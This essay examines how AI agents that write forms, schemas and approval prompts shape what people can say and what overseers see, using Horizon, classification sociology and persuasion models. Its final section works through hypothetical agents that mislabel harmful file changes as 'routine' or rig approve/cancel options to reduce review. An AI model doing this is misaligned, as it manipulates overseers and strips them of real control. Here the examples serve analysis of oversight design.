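# When AI systems design the forms, categories and protocols humans must use

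## What a form lets people say and lets overseers see

A form is a fixed set of questions with a fixed set of permitted answers. Tax returns, hospital intake sheets and complaint pages are forms, and so is the box where a computer user approves or refuses a program's request to delete a file. Whoever writes a form decides which facts people can record and which replies they can give. People used to do this job, but AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, now write questions and answer options for the people who use and supervise them.

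Suppose such an agent keeps the books of a small shop. At the end of the month the till is £400 short of the amount in the accounts, so the agent stops and asks the owner whether to cover the shortfall in cash, by bank transfer, or out of next month's drawings. The owner remembers that somebody entered a £400 sale twice, so no money is missing and all three answers are wrong.

Anthropic's documentation for developers describes how its Claude models can write up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, with two to four options each, for the developer's application to display. The documentation warns that the options "won't always cover what users want" and leaves it to the developer to add a box for other answers.

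The accounting problem has a real precedent in Horizon, a computer system designed by people, on which British Post Office branches kept their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that Horizon could produce losses that were "illusory rather than real". A branch still had to clear any discrepancy before it could move on to the next trading period. Most branches had three options on the screen, listed in Okafor's (2021) slides for Post Office staff, *Replacing the term ‘Settle Centrally’*: make good in cash, make good by cheque, or "Settle Centrally". Under Post Office guidance, settling centrally meant accepting the loss or gain, unless the branch also followed a separate dispute process. None of the on-screen options meant "this figure is wrong". Okafor announces a new name for the third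 option, "Review or Dispute", and a new definition, under which the amount waits in a holding account for payment, correction, dispute or investigation.

### The parts of a form

The agent's question to the shopkeeper is based on a *schema*, which specifies the fields of a form or database, the type of each field and the values allowed. This schema has one field, the method of repayment, and three allowed values. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software, includes schemas of this kind. An application can build the input form from the schema and then check the user's reply against it. The standard calls such a structured request to the user in the middle of a task *elicitation*.

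Each value is a *category*, which records different cases as the same. "Cash" would cover a shopkeeper who borrowed from the till, one who gave a customer too much change, and one who thinks the figure is wrong but picks an answer so they can go home. A *residual category* is an "other" or "none of the above" option for cases that fit none of the named categories. Sociologists of classification study residual categories as a subject in their own right. The agent's question has no such option. Some software does not let the agent decide whether to include one. OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat services, always adds an "Other" answer itself.

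*Free text* is an answer in the person's own words rather than a choice from a list. It would have let the owner write "duplicate sale", but an agent does not always receive the person's words intact. *AskQuestion* (lincos, 2026), a bug report to the makers of the code editor Cursor, describes a session in which the editor relayed the wrong text to the agent.

A *default* is the answer that is recorded if the person changes nothing. If the agent had preselected "cash" and carried on after a minute, the owner's silence would have been recorded as an agreement to pay. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, briefly had a similar timer in July 2026. *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (nocode.tech, 2026) reports that after 60 seconds without a reply, the software instructed the model to proceed on its best judgment. Anthropic then announced in a release note that question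 dialogs would no longer continue by themselves unless the user chose that setting.

A *hard stop* is a point where the person cannot proceed without giving a permitted answer. Horizon's block on opening the next trading period was one. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a milder version. Its *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the instructions for a question tool, makes every question compulsory unless the agent marks it as optional.

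The *interaction protocol* is the set of rules on who may ask, answer, refuse or amend, and in what order. The shop's agent asks and the owner answers, but the owner has no turn in which to ask where the £400 came from. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) requires applications to give users clear ways to decline or cancel a request, and to let them revise their answers on a form before sending it. Those rules would let the owner refuse the question but would not supply the missing answer.

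An *overseer* is a person who must judge, approve, correct or stop a system. The owner is an overseer, as are reviewers, officials and regulators. A *designing agent* is an AI system that writes the form, schema or protocol that people then use.

A model that fills in a form can make different mistakes from one that designs it. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions with no valid answer, in arithmetic, specialist knowledge and medical decisions. Models that had gone through alignment training, which is meant to make them helpful, often picked an invalid option anyway. Anyone who has the true answer can find this kind of mistake by comparing it with the model's answer. Flaws in a form's design are harder to detect, because every entry can be correct by the form's own terms.

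Sorting answers, usually free text, into categories is another separate task. If a person has already fixed the categories, a model that sorts the answers has little discretion. If the model also invents the categories, it is designing a schema after the answers are in, and an overseer who reads only the totals depends on that schema as much as on any questionnaire.

### Many situations, one record

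A schema is a mapping *f* from situations to records. If two different situations, *x* and *y*, produce the same record, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), and any later analysis *g* of that record gives *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*)). Even a better statistician or a larger model cannot distinguish *x* from *y* using the record alone. Information theory has a general version of this, the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

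With Horizon's third button, "Settle Centrally", for example, a branch manager who accepted a loss and another who did not believe it but needed to start the next trading period could both press the button, and it would create the same entry. The argument applies only to analysis of the records alone. Someone who also had the log of calls to the dispute team, or who telephoned the two managers, could tell the two cases apart.

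We can measure the information a form loses in this way. For example, a company might receive 100 complaints, of which 50 concern billing, 25 delay, 15 staff conduct and 10 system faults. *Entropy* measures a reader's average uncertainty about a complaint's category before reading it. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A category with share *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), so the four categories give 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32, or about 1.74 bits. In each version of the form below, a complaint's true subject determines its label, so the entropy of the labels equals the information they carry about the subject.

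| Version of the form | Recorded totals | Entropy | System faults in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | Billing 50, delay 25, staff conduct 15, system faults 10 | 1.74 bits | All 10, under their own name |
| Staff conduct and system faults merged into "other" | Billing 50, delay 25, other 25 | 1.50 bits | 40% of "other" |
| No "other"; those 25 people choose billing | Billing 75, delay 25 | 0.81 bits | Invisible, inside "billing" |
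| Billing and delay merged | Billing or delay 75, staff conduct 15, system faults 10 | 1.05 bits | All 10, under their own name |

Merging the categories into "other" loses 0.24 bits of information. An overseer who finds a quarter of all complaints there has a reason to pull some of the files and, if the company kept the original letters, will discover that two in five describe a fault in the system. Without an "other", the 25 people whose complaints fit no category pick the closest one. The overseer then sees what looks like a very large billing problem and may well hire more billing staff. The totals no longer show the system faults or any sign that the categories did not fit.

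In the last version of the form, unlike the earlier ones, losing more bits does not mean more harm. Merging billing with delay loses 0.69 bits, nearly three times as much as the merger into "other", yet an overseer looking for system faults can still see all of them. For a manager who has to divide staff between the billing office and the delivery depot, merging billing with delay is the worse of the two. Entropy cannot show which ranking is right, because it depends only on the sizes of the categories and would be the same if "system faults" and "delay" swapped sizes.

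Measuring the loss in bits also makes hiding rare things look less harmful than it is. Merging categories loses their combined share multiplied by the entropy of the split inside the merged group, and a very lopsided split has little entropy. If one complaint in a hundred reports a gas leak and the form groups it with 49 about billing, the loss is only 0.07 bits. Few people would consider that the mildest mistake in this example. The harm depends on which distinction was lost and what somebody would have done had they seen it.

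An auditor needs both the shorter and the longer list of categories to calculate how much information a form loses, because the loss in bits is a difference between the two. An auditor who has only the shorter list can calculate 0.81 bits and see no sign of a problem. The longer list is more detailed but still incomplete, since "staff conduct" may include both rudeness and theft.

### What the overseer can tell the system

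The limit also applies in the other direction, when a person answers and a system acts on the answer. Four questions with four options each, one choice per question, allow 256 different replies, or at most 8 bits. That is a small capacity, but the shopkeeper would have needed only one bit if there had been a question about whether the figure was right.

Approval prompts are the most restrictive forms. In a sample program from Anthropic's documentation, the user types "y" to let the agent act, and the program treats anything else as a denial, including "Yes, but leave the second folder alone" and "what does this command do?" This errs on the side of safety. The same documentation describes richer replies, such as approving with changes or suggesting an alternative, but the developer has to build them before an overseer can use them.

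A system can also misread an answer because it is wrong about which alternatives the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this error in robots that infer people's preferences from their choices. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging, and the robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. The robot would then conclude that the shopper likes paying more for less. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot believes that the person gave the worst possible feedback for their true goal, and it shifts strongly towards the opposite of that goal. Some of these errors do less damage than others, and the paper suggests that designers might reduce the harm by leaning towards the less damaging kinds.

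An agent that wrote the three options can identify which buttons the shopkeeper had. It would make the corresponding mistake later if it took "cash" as evidence that the shopkeeper agreed about the shortfall. The shopkeeper had no way to disagree, so the choice isn't evidence of agreement.

A question that looks reasonable can cause a task to fail. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for simulated users, reports a task in which the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The task succeeded when the agent worked from the original request without asking a question.

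### Why people use forms anyway

People put up with all this because forms do several things that open conversation does badly, including comparing and counting. If every branch or patient answers the same question, a reader can compare the answers side by side. Counting depends on the same merging that causes the trouble, because someone has to decide to ignore how two complaints differ before both can be counted as complaints about billing.

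People who build agents want users to be able to answer questions quickly. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take unnecessarily long, so the company built a tool for multiple-choice questions. The software consultancy SSW advises its readers to have an AI assistant propose options A, B and C and ask for a single letter, which is quicker than writing a reply. The system prompt in *IntentRL* (2026), a paper on training agents to clarify research requests, requires exactly one question with two or three answer choices, to avoid burdening the user. This is sensible for busy users, but convenience favours short lists, which are more likely to lack the right answer.

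A good form also reminds people of what they would otherwise leave out, and an agent that asks about a missing detail could do the same. So far, the evidence that agents manage this is weak. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. When a question did address an omission, the agent met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on tasks that called for an action, but in only 10 of 33 on tasks that called for information. For those same information requirements, the rate was 61% when the agent worked from the original request. The simulated users may partly explain these results, since an agent can recover only what they are able to tell it.

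A company that replaced its complaint form with a blank page would still need categories, because its managers would want monthly totals, and the clerk or model that sorted the letters would have to choose them. But the company would still have the letters, so somebody who distrusted the totals could reread them and sort them differently.

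## The sociology of classification

The clerk who sorts a company's complaint letters does a kind of work that sociologists have studied in hospitals, offices and government departments. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally, the sorting follows one consistent principle and everything fits into exactly one box. They found no working system that met these conditions and doubt that any could. For example, librarians who follow the Library of Congress scheme may also put best-sellers on a separate shelf, which adds a second principle without changing any book's catalogue number.

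A *standard*, in their terms, is a set of agreed rules for producing things. More than one community uses it, it lasts, and it lets people in different places make things that work together. Standards are hard to change, and people do not always adopt the best one. The three repayment options in the shopkeeper's example are a classification but hardly a standard, because an agent wrote them for one person on one occasion. The Model Context Protocol is much closer to one.

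The distinction limits how far Bowker and Star's book applies to AI. Much of the book describes how categories shared by many institutions slowly become entrenched. A question that an agent writes once and discards has no time to become entrenched. But if thousands of companies used the same model and it kept offering similar options, those options could work like a standard that nobody had agreed to.

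### Why people stop noticing categories

Bowker and Star argue that people notice a category only when it breaks down or someone fights over it. Otherwise it is built into permits, software and training, and its users treat it as part of the world. Their evidence is mainly historical. They used the archives of the World Health Organization and its predecessors to study the International Classification of Diseases, which officials have revised about every ten years since the 1890s. They write that the decisions behind the design of many other standards from that period are lost.

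People have fought over the race categories on American government forms. In October 1997 a federal directive let people choose more than one race. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington for the change. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they expected the new answers to blur distinctions that mattered for policy. Both sides had a point, since an extra option can let some people answer accurately but make other groups harder to count.

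Star traces her interest in residual categories to her childhood in Rhode Island, where children greeted a newcomer by asking "what are you?" Most could answer with some mixture of Italian, French or Portuguese. When Star said she was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, the children looked puzzled or asked whether she wasn't Catholic.

Cases in a residual category may have nothing in common except that the designer did not name them. By 1948, the disease classification divided deaths caused by animals according to whether the animal was venomous, and only dogs and rats had their own categories. A reader of those totals could not tell how many people were killed by bulls and how many by wolves. Bowker and Star also counted seven residual categories among the folders on one of their own computers, including "misc." and "to do". These did little damage because the owner could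 open a folder and see what it contained.

### When a life does not fit its category

A person's life and the categories officials assign to it can pull in different directions or change at different speeds. Bowker and Star call this strain *torque*, after the twisting force in mechanics. They introduce the idea with tuberculosis patients and develop it through race classification in South Africa under apartheid.

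Two South African laws of 1950, the Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act, required officials to classify everyone by race and restricted where people could live and work according to their classification. The four basic groups were Europeans, Asiatics, people of mixed race or "coloureds", and "natives". Officials first classified people by the boxes ticked in the 1951 census, and the census director could later change a person's entry after notice and a hearing. In everyday encounters, police and tram conductors judged race by appearance. There was no scientific definition of race to settle disagreements. By 1985, the country's racial laws filled more than 3,000 pages.

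Different laws could also classify the same person differently. The child of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area under one act, then be classed as African on an identity card at sixteen and have to leave home. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician with a coloured father and a white mother, was first classed as white. Officials reclassified him as coloured after apartheid began, and twice more as he married women of different races and moved house. He crossed the race lines for the fifth time at fifty, when he and his Asian wife both became coloured and could legally live together with their children.

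In one case, a misprinted passbook sent a man to jail. Black South Africans had to carry a passbook recording their jobs, taxes and much else. Police arrested an illiterate man from Natal, known in the record as D.L., for allegedly removing pages from his. He could not pay the fine, went to jail, and afterwards could not find work because he had a prison record. A friend then discovered that the printers had left out pages 33 to 48 and bound in pages 49 to 64 twice. The Supreme Court set aside his conviction on appeal.

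The evidence is historical, much of it from reports that the researcher Muriel Horrell compiled at the time, and it leaves little doubt that the classifications ruined lives. It is less clear how much of the damage came from torque. Black South Africans whom officials classified exactly as the law intended still could not spend more than 72 hours in a white area without special permission. More accurate categories would have spared Wilkinson some trouble but would not have helped them. Vagueness even helped a few people. A man called Mr T., who looked coloured but traded in an African area, reportedly asked an official to classify him as African so that he could keep trading there, and the official did.

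A good fit between people and a form's categories is therefore weak evidence that the form is harmless. An auditor also has to know what happens to people after their category goes into the record.

### Being counted and being managed

Nurses had the opposite problem to D.L. Too little of their work was recorded. Hospitals often included nursing in the price of a room, so an administrator looking for savings could not see what the nurses did. Researchers at the University of Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of standard names for nursing tasks. The examples Bowker and Star reproduce include airway management, checking the emergency cart, spiritual support and humour.

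The designers wanted nurses in different hospitals to use the same names, so that researchers could compare their work. They also wanted the catalogue to include work that outsiders overlook, and nurses to keep control over how they did it. Bowker and Star's account, based on documents and interviews with the catalogue's designers, shows how these aims conflict. Common names allow comparison but omit local differences. A detailed list makes more work visible, but also lets a manager time each task, give it to cheaper staff, or question the time a nurse spends on an intervention such as humour. If the designers leave out the detail, nurses keep their discretion but the work becomes invisible again. As a compromise, the catalogue gives each intervention a name, a definition and a list of possible activities from which the nurse chooses.

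Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* independently supports the claim that official records miss nursing work. Ngin found that nurses keep administrative records, most of which enter the patient's file, and clinical records, most of which do not. The nurses found the clinical records more useful. The evidence for the other half of the argument, that visibility brings control, is weaker. Bowker and Star show that the designers faced this risk and made choices because of it, but do not measure whether hospitals that adopted the catalogue supervised nurses more closely.

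Staff who fill in records often understand such risks, and it affects what they write. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, working with Egon Bittner, tried to learn from the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles how it selected patients for treatment, but much of the information they wanted was missing. Garfinkel argued in 1967 that there were "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records.

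One reason is that completing every field takes a therapist's time now, for the benefit of a future researcher whose questions are unknown. Another is that clinic staff write for colleagues who already know the patient and the routine, so a short note may be clear to them even if it baffles an outsider. Staff also know that somebody may later ask whether the clinic treated the patient properly. Garfinkel compared two ways of reading a file. An *actuarial* reader treats it like a bank statement, in which each entry means the same to everyone and the entries add up. A *contractual* reader uses it to work out what the clinic and the patient owed each other, and for that purpose staff may want notes that leave room for interpretation. If Garfinkel is right, making more fields compulsory is unlikely to produce a good actuarial record, because staff will still have the same reasons to write as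 they do.

Garfinkel's evidence comes from fieldwork at a single clinic. *Psychiatric records* studied outpatient care at 35 clinics in New York City for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its findings fit his argument. The records always included diagnosis and identifying data, which the clinics needed to get paid, but documented mental status and medical history poorly. Payment is a plausible cause, although a name and a diagnosis are also quicker to write down than a history. The psychologist Ginsberg, who applied Garfinkel's argument to such distortions in a 1999 letter, wanted providers to take a longer view of their records and payers to anticipate how their demands for data would change what providers write.

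An agent that designs an intake form could have the same problem. It may learn from old files that staff always complete certain fields and conclude that those fields matter most, when staff completed them only because somebody paid for it.

### People who change to fit the record

A classification can also change the people it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the *looping effect*: experts classify people, the people respond, and the experts then have to revise the classification because the people are no longer quite the same. *Kinds of People* (Hacking 2006) illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970, after some sensational cases, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people then showed the expected symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and the larger number became part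 of the standard description of the disorder. Therapists encouraged further personalities to come out. In 1991 Hacking visited a bar for people with split personalities, although he had written in 1986 that they would never have their own bars as gay people did.

Hacking insists that a name does not do this alone. In his account, the process requires five elements: the classification, the people, the institutions, the knowledge about those people (true or not), and the experts who produce it. In this case the institutions included clinics, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows. An approval prompt that a user sees for three seconds has nothing like that behind it, but a category that a benefits office, a school and a doctor all use might.

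Hacking's evidence is a historical case study, based partly on his own visits to training courses, and it can't fully separate changes in patients from therapists looking harder. He takes no side on whether the disorder was ever real, and claims only that people could live and experience themselves as multiples in 1985 but not in 1955. The extent of looping is disputed. Tsou (2025) critically examines Hacking's argument that looping makes the categories of the human sciences inherently unstable. Hacking warned from the start that no two cases would follow the same story, and by 2006 he had given up the idea that there is a distinct class of "interactive kinds".

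Even a slight tendency for people to adapt to a form's categories matters to someone who checks the form by its results. Suppose that 20% of applicants choose "other" in the first year and 5% in the third. The designer may have improved the categories, or applicants may have learned which answers lead to approval, and the totals would look the same either way.

Computer systems can change work in a similar way, which the computer scientist Philip Agre called *capture* in the 1990s. *Surveillance and capture* contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one takes its images from the secret police, who watch people while they go about their business. In the capture model, organisations reorganise what people do so that computers can track it as it happens.

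In Agre's account, an analyst first breaks an activity into basic units and writes a "grammar" of the ways they can be combined. The organisation then makes people act in those units, and gives them forms, scanners or software that report each one. Managers can then store, compare and audit the reports. A delivery driver's morning, for instance, might become a sequence of "arrived", "scanned", "handed over" and "departed". Ten minutes spent helping a customer carry a box upstairs has no unit, so on the screen it looks like a slow handover. If the company rewards speed, the driver will probably stop helping, and the record will become accurate because the work has changed to fit it.

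Agre illustrates capture, a conceptual model, with systems from many fields but does not estimate how often the reorganisation does harm. In a 1994 newsletter that Elon University has excerpted, he discussed truck tracking and warehouse bar codes and remarked that people could use such schemes for good or ill. The model helps explain a weakness in the usual test of a schema, which compares its records with what people do. After a successful capture, the two will agree because people have changed what they do to fit the schema.

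### The argument over The Coordinator

The Coordinator, a message system from the 1980s, made its users' intentions part of a schema. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores based it on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that J. L. Austin began and John Searle formalised. According to the theory, people do things by speaking. Saying "I'll send it on Friday", for example, creates a commitment as well as describing a plan. Someone writing a message in The Coordinator picked its type from a short list, wrote the content as ordinary text, and entered how it related in time to other messages. The software then kept track of who had promised what to whom. Winograd and Flores diagrammed the possible moves. After a request, the other person could promise, refuse or make a counter-offer, and the exchange normally ended when the requester declared the job done.

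In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) argued that this design carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". She drew on studies of real conversation, in which the listener's response helps to settle what the speaker meant. "Could you look at this?" may become a request only when a colleague treats it as one. The Coordinator's users had to specify what they meant in advance, in the software's vocabulary. Their choices left a record that others could use to hold them to account. The designers presented this as self-improvement for people they considered mostly unaware of their own commitments.

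Suchman drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers with customised cars. Adults classed them as "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose membership they could police themselves. Suchman concluded from this that people fight over who controls a category system. She also pointed to a tension in the designers' claims, since they offered the software as a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere" yet reported that it worked best where authority was already stable and users felt secure in their positions.

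Suchman argues mostly from the designers' publications. Her evidence about use consists of earlier field reports that people took up some features of The Coordinator and ignored others. These reports suggest that the categories fitted the work badly, but also that users could avoid them fairly easily, which would weaken her argument that the categories disciplined users.

Winograd (1994) replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* that Suchman had mistaken a practical tool for a complete theory of human conversation. He argued that a choreographer who writes down a dance in formal notation can still study it in other ways. His main defence was an analogy with bookkeeping. Winograd's grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. As the firm grew, he needed written records for himself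 and the tax authorities. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers cannot rely on people knowing each other, so it needs categories that strangers will interpret in the same way. If every firm or clerk had its own accounting method, two companies could not check their books against each other.

Winograd then accepted much of what Suchman had said. He held that explicit categories suit some settings better than others, and reported that the approach had succeeded far more in handling engineering changes at a large manufacturer than in organising discussion among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People were more likely to welcome the structure where they already worked with a jumble of paper forms, and to resent it where they had been using ordinary email. He agreed that the people who do the work must take part in describing it, and that it is dangerous to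 believe any representation captures everything that matters to them. These reports come from a designer's experience and include no figures, but they do describe actual use.

The bookkeeping analogy is a good one, but the Post Office's Horizon system shows its limits. Horizon gave thousands of branches one shared, explicit set of accounting categories, as Winograd recommends, but it had no button for a disputed figure. Head office could have added one without any loss of coordination. Winograd's argument establishes that large organisations need some common structure, but it is no reason to prefer the particular structure a designer happened to choose.

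In *Speech Acts and Voices*, her reply to Winograd and twelve other commentators, Suchman (1995) shifted the argument to who defines general categories, who has to live with them, and whose purposes they serve. She did not object to such categories in themselves. She wrote that a scheme isn't oppressive just because it reflects managers' concerns, but that when its designers present those concerns as universal, they obscure other people's. One commentator had proposed judging such software on performance rather than politics. Suchman answered that somebody has to choose the measure of performance, and that members of an organisation may want different things from it.

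She conceded that her critique rested on texts and that she had not studied The Coordinator in use. She also agreed with another commentator that only empirical study of the categories, their setting and the people affected can establish whom a scheme constrains and whom it helps. She still regarded the premises of Winograd and Flores as incompatible with her own values. But the two sides had come quite close to agreeing that each scheme has to be examined individually, which is the point that matters most for judging a new form.

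### From silence to harm

Bowker and Star write that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They call this silencing inescapable, and "not bad, but dangerous", though readers sometimes treat the claim as an accusation against whatever form they are examining.

Every form records some different situations as the same, so the general claim hardly needs history to support it. But it can't be used to tell which forms are harmful, because it is as true of a folder named "misc." as of Horizon's menu. To show that a particular scheme does harm, a critic has to name a distinction it loses and a person who needed that distinction, and explain why the person could not convey the information in some other way. The critic also needs a workable alternative that would do better overall. The dispute about multiracial answers shows why, since the proposed remedy had opponents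 with interests of their own.

The case studies can't show how common such harm is either. Apartheid, multiple personality and The Coordinator all attracted scholars because they were extreme or contested, and scholars rarely study forms that work well. But the cases do identify mechanisms to look for in a form that an AI system has written, whether or not anyone intended them.

Bowker and Star warn that a designer who ignores how people will use a system, and what its terms mean to them, will produce something "either oppressive or irrelevant". They recommend treating a classification as a balance between groups with different needs, and recording who shaped it and why, so that later users can reopen the decision. They also advise designers to pay attention to what a classification excludes, including which cases end up under "other".

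An agent could follow some of this more easily than a committee can. Each time it writes a question, it could save the options it considered and rejected, which the makers of most nineteenth-century standards failed to do. Consultation is harder because an agent may write its question in the middle of a task and need the answer in seconds, whereas Winograd's customers could correct a diagram of their own work before the software was installed. The people affected could still help write the agent's general instructions, such as a rule that every question about a debt must include a way to dispute it.

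## Two formal models of power over evidence and options

A branch manager who knew exactly how Horizon's menu worked would still have had only its three buttons. Two models, one from economics and one from political science, generalize this point. In both, the person deciding is rational, understands the design, knows what the designer wants and is told nothing false. The designer controls the evidence the person sees in one model and the options they can choose from in the other, and in both cases still gets an outcome the person would not have chosen freely.

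### Designing the evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a *sender*, who designs a source of information, and a *receiver*, who sees what it produces, updates their beliefs by the rules of probability (hence "Bayesian"), and then acts. In the main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including the forensic tests and the questions for an expert witness, but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

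The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that makes mistakes. Suppose it flags every guilty defendant and a share *q* of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 + 70*q*, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge convicts a flagged defendant if 30/(30 + 70*q*) is at least 0.5, so *q* can be as high as 3/7. At *q* = 3/7, the test flags 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

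The prosecutor gains nothing by letting the test miss guilty people, since each miss loses a conviction and makes the flag less convincing. If the test flagged any more innocent people, the probability that a flagged person is guilty would fall below 0.5 and the judge would acquit everyone.

| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |
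| The prosecutor's best design | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows why the prosecutor chose this test, but that does not help her. A flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she has no reason to prefer acquittal. Her beliefs are also correct on average. After the test she assigns a 0.5 chance of guilt to 60% of defendants and no chance to the other 40%, which averages out at the original 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only limit rationality places on the beliefs a sender can produce is that they must average out at the original probability.

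The judge is right 70% of the time, as often as if there had been no investigation. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, obtain a similar result with an AI agent as the sender. A human guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The agent knows the answers and wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the agent's best design leaves the human no more accurate than someone who never heard from it. If the answers are related, the human may guess better, but the number of correct guesses can't rise by more than half. The largest gain in the paper's examples is about 26%.

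An agent that sorts its own actions for review could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose it proposes 100 changes to a company's files, of which 72 are harmless and 28 are changes the owner would want to stop. The owner lets a group of changes through unread if at least 90% of them are harmless. The agent wants as few interruptions as possible, and it decides which changes to label "routine" and which to label "needs review". If it labeled them accurately, the owner would review 28. But it can label 80 changes "routine", including 8 harmful ones, and the group will still go through unread because 72 of the 80 are harmless, which is 90%. The owner then reviews only the other 20.

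The label is honest as long as the owner knows that one in ten changes labelled routine is harmful. In practice the agent would have to sort changes by some feature, such as the number of files affected, and might not find one that separates the cases so neatly. If it did, the owner would see that every change sent for review needed it, just as the judge acquits only people who are certainly innocent. This might make the owner trust the sorting more, although the harmful changes that got through are all among those labelled routine.

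### Designing the options

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model a local committee that proposes a budget, such as a school budget, to voters. The committee, or *agenda setter*, wants to spend as much as possible. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, the law determines how much the community spends.

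In a simple case, a single voter's ideal budget is 50, and rejecting the setter's proposal leads to a fallback budget of 20. The voter dislikes any budget in proportion to its distance from 50. The fallback is 30 away from the ideal, so any proposal between 20 and 80 is at least as good. The setter proposes 80 and the voter accepts, assuming an indifferent voter says yes. If rival groups could propose other budgets, the voter could hold out for 50. With many voters, the setter has to find the largest budget that at least half of them prefer to the fallback.

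The setter gains more when the fallback is worse. The voter would accept a budget of 100 if rejecting it meant a budget of 0, but only 60 if rejecting it meant 40. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when the committee may raise some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback. For the same reason, they were sceptical of an American proposal to make federal programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but the threat of a zero budget could help an agency get more money for a programme that nobody wanted to lose.

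Suppose an agent is archiving old files. The owner wants 50 files archived, and an earlier run archived 20. The agent proposes a total of 80 in a prompt with two buttons, "approve" and "cancel". Cancelling leaves the total at 20, which the owner likes no better than 80, so the owner approves. The log records that the owner agreed to 80.

If the prompt also has an "edit" button, the owner changes 80 to 50. An agent that expects this has nothing to gain by asking for 80, so the button can be useful even if people rarely press it. The button also has to be easy to use. If editing is as much trouble for the owner as missing the ideal by 10 files, the agent can still get 60.

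In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the committee cannot change it, but an agent that writes the prompt may also decide what "cancel" does. If cancelling undoes the earlier run, so that no files are archived, the owner will accept archiving 100.

### Whether AI agents fit the assumptions

In both models, the designer has an aim of its own, commits to a design before the other person acts, and knows that person's preferences. The other person understands the design but has no independent evidence in the first model and can't make a counter-proposal in the second.

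A well-aligned agent has no aim that conflicts with the owner's, but the owner may have only the same buttons for responding to its mistakes. If the archiving agent sincerely believes that the owner wants 80 files archived, it proposes 80, and the owner approves for the same reason as before. Romer and Rosenthal did not think their setter had to be cynical either, and their typical case was a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs better schools. Sincere mistakes differ in that the agent may also propose too few files, and a well-meaning agent has no reason to leave out the edit button.

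A designer's mistake can harm the receiver more than a deliberate strategy does. The judge is never worse off with the test than without it, because she knows how often it is wrong. But suppose the agent sorting file changes has misjudged its own line, so that "routine" contains 20 harmful changes when it told the owner to expect 8. The owner then lets through a pile that is only 78% harmless. Without labels, the owner would have reviewed all 100 changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in real life, limited rationality may be the reason. But a receiver who reasons perfectly could suffer the same harm if given the wrong error rate.

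Ordinary training may also give models an aim of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that this reward rises when users believe the model has followed their instructions, so training turns the model's statements into a persuasion signal. This is plausible for what a model says about its own work. It is weaker evidence about forms, because a model can aim to satisfy users without aiming to make them review less.

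Whether agents commit to a design depends on when they write it. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider commitment realistic where, for example, researchers register a clinical trial in advance or a school fixes its grading policy. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a company also commits to how its language model will respond when it deploys the model with fixed weights. An agent likewise commits when it writes an intake form that thousands of people then fill in. But an agent that writes an approval prompt in the middle of a task may already know the facts of the case and can choose the prompt's categories to suit them.

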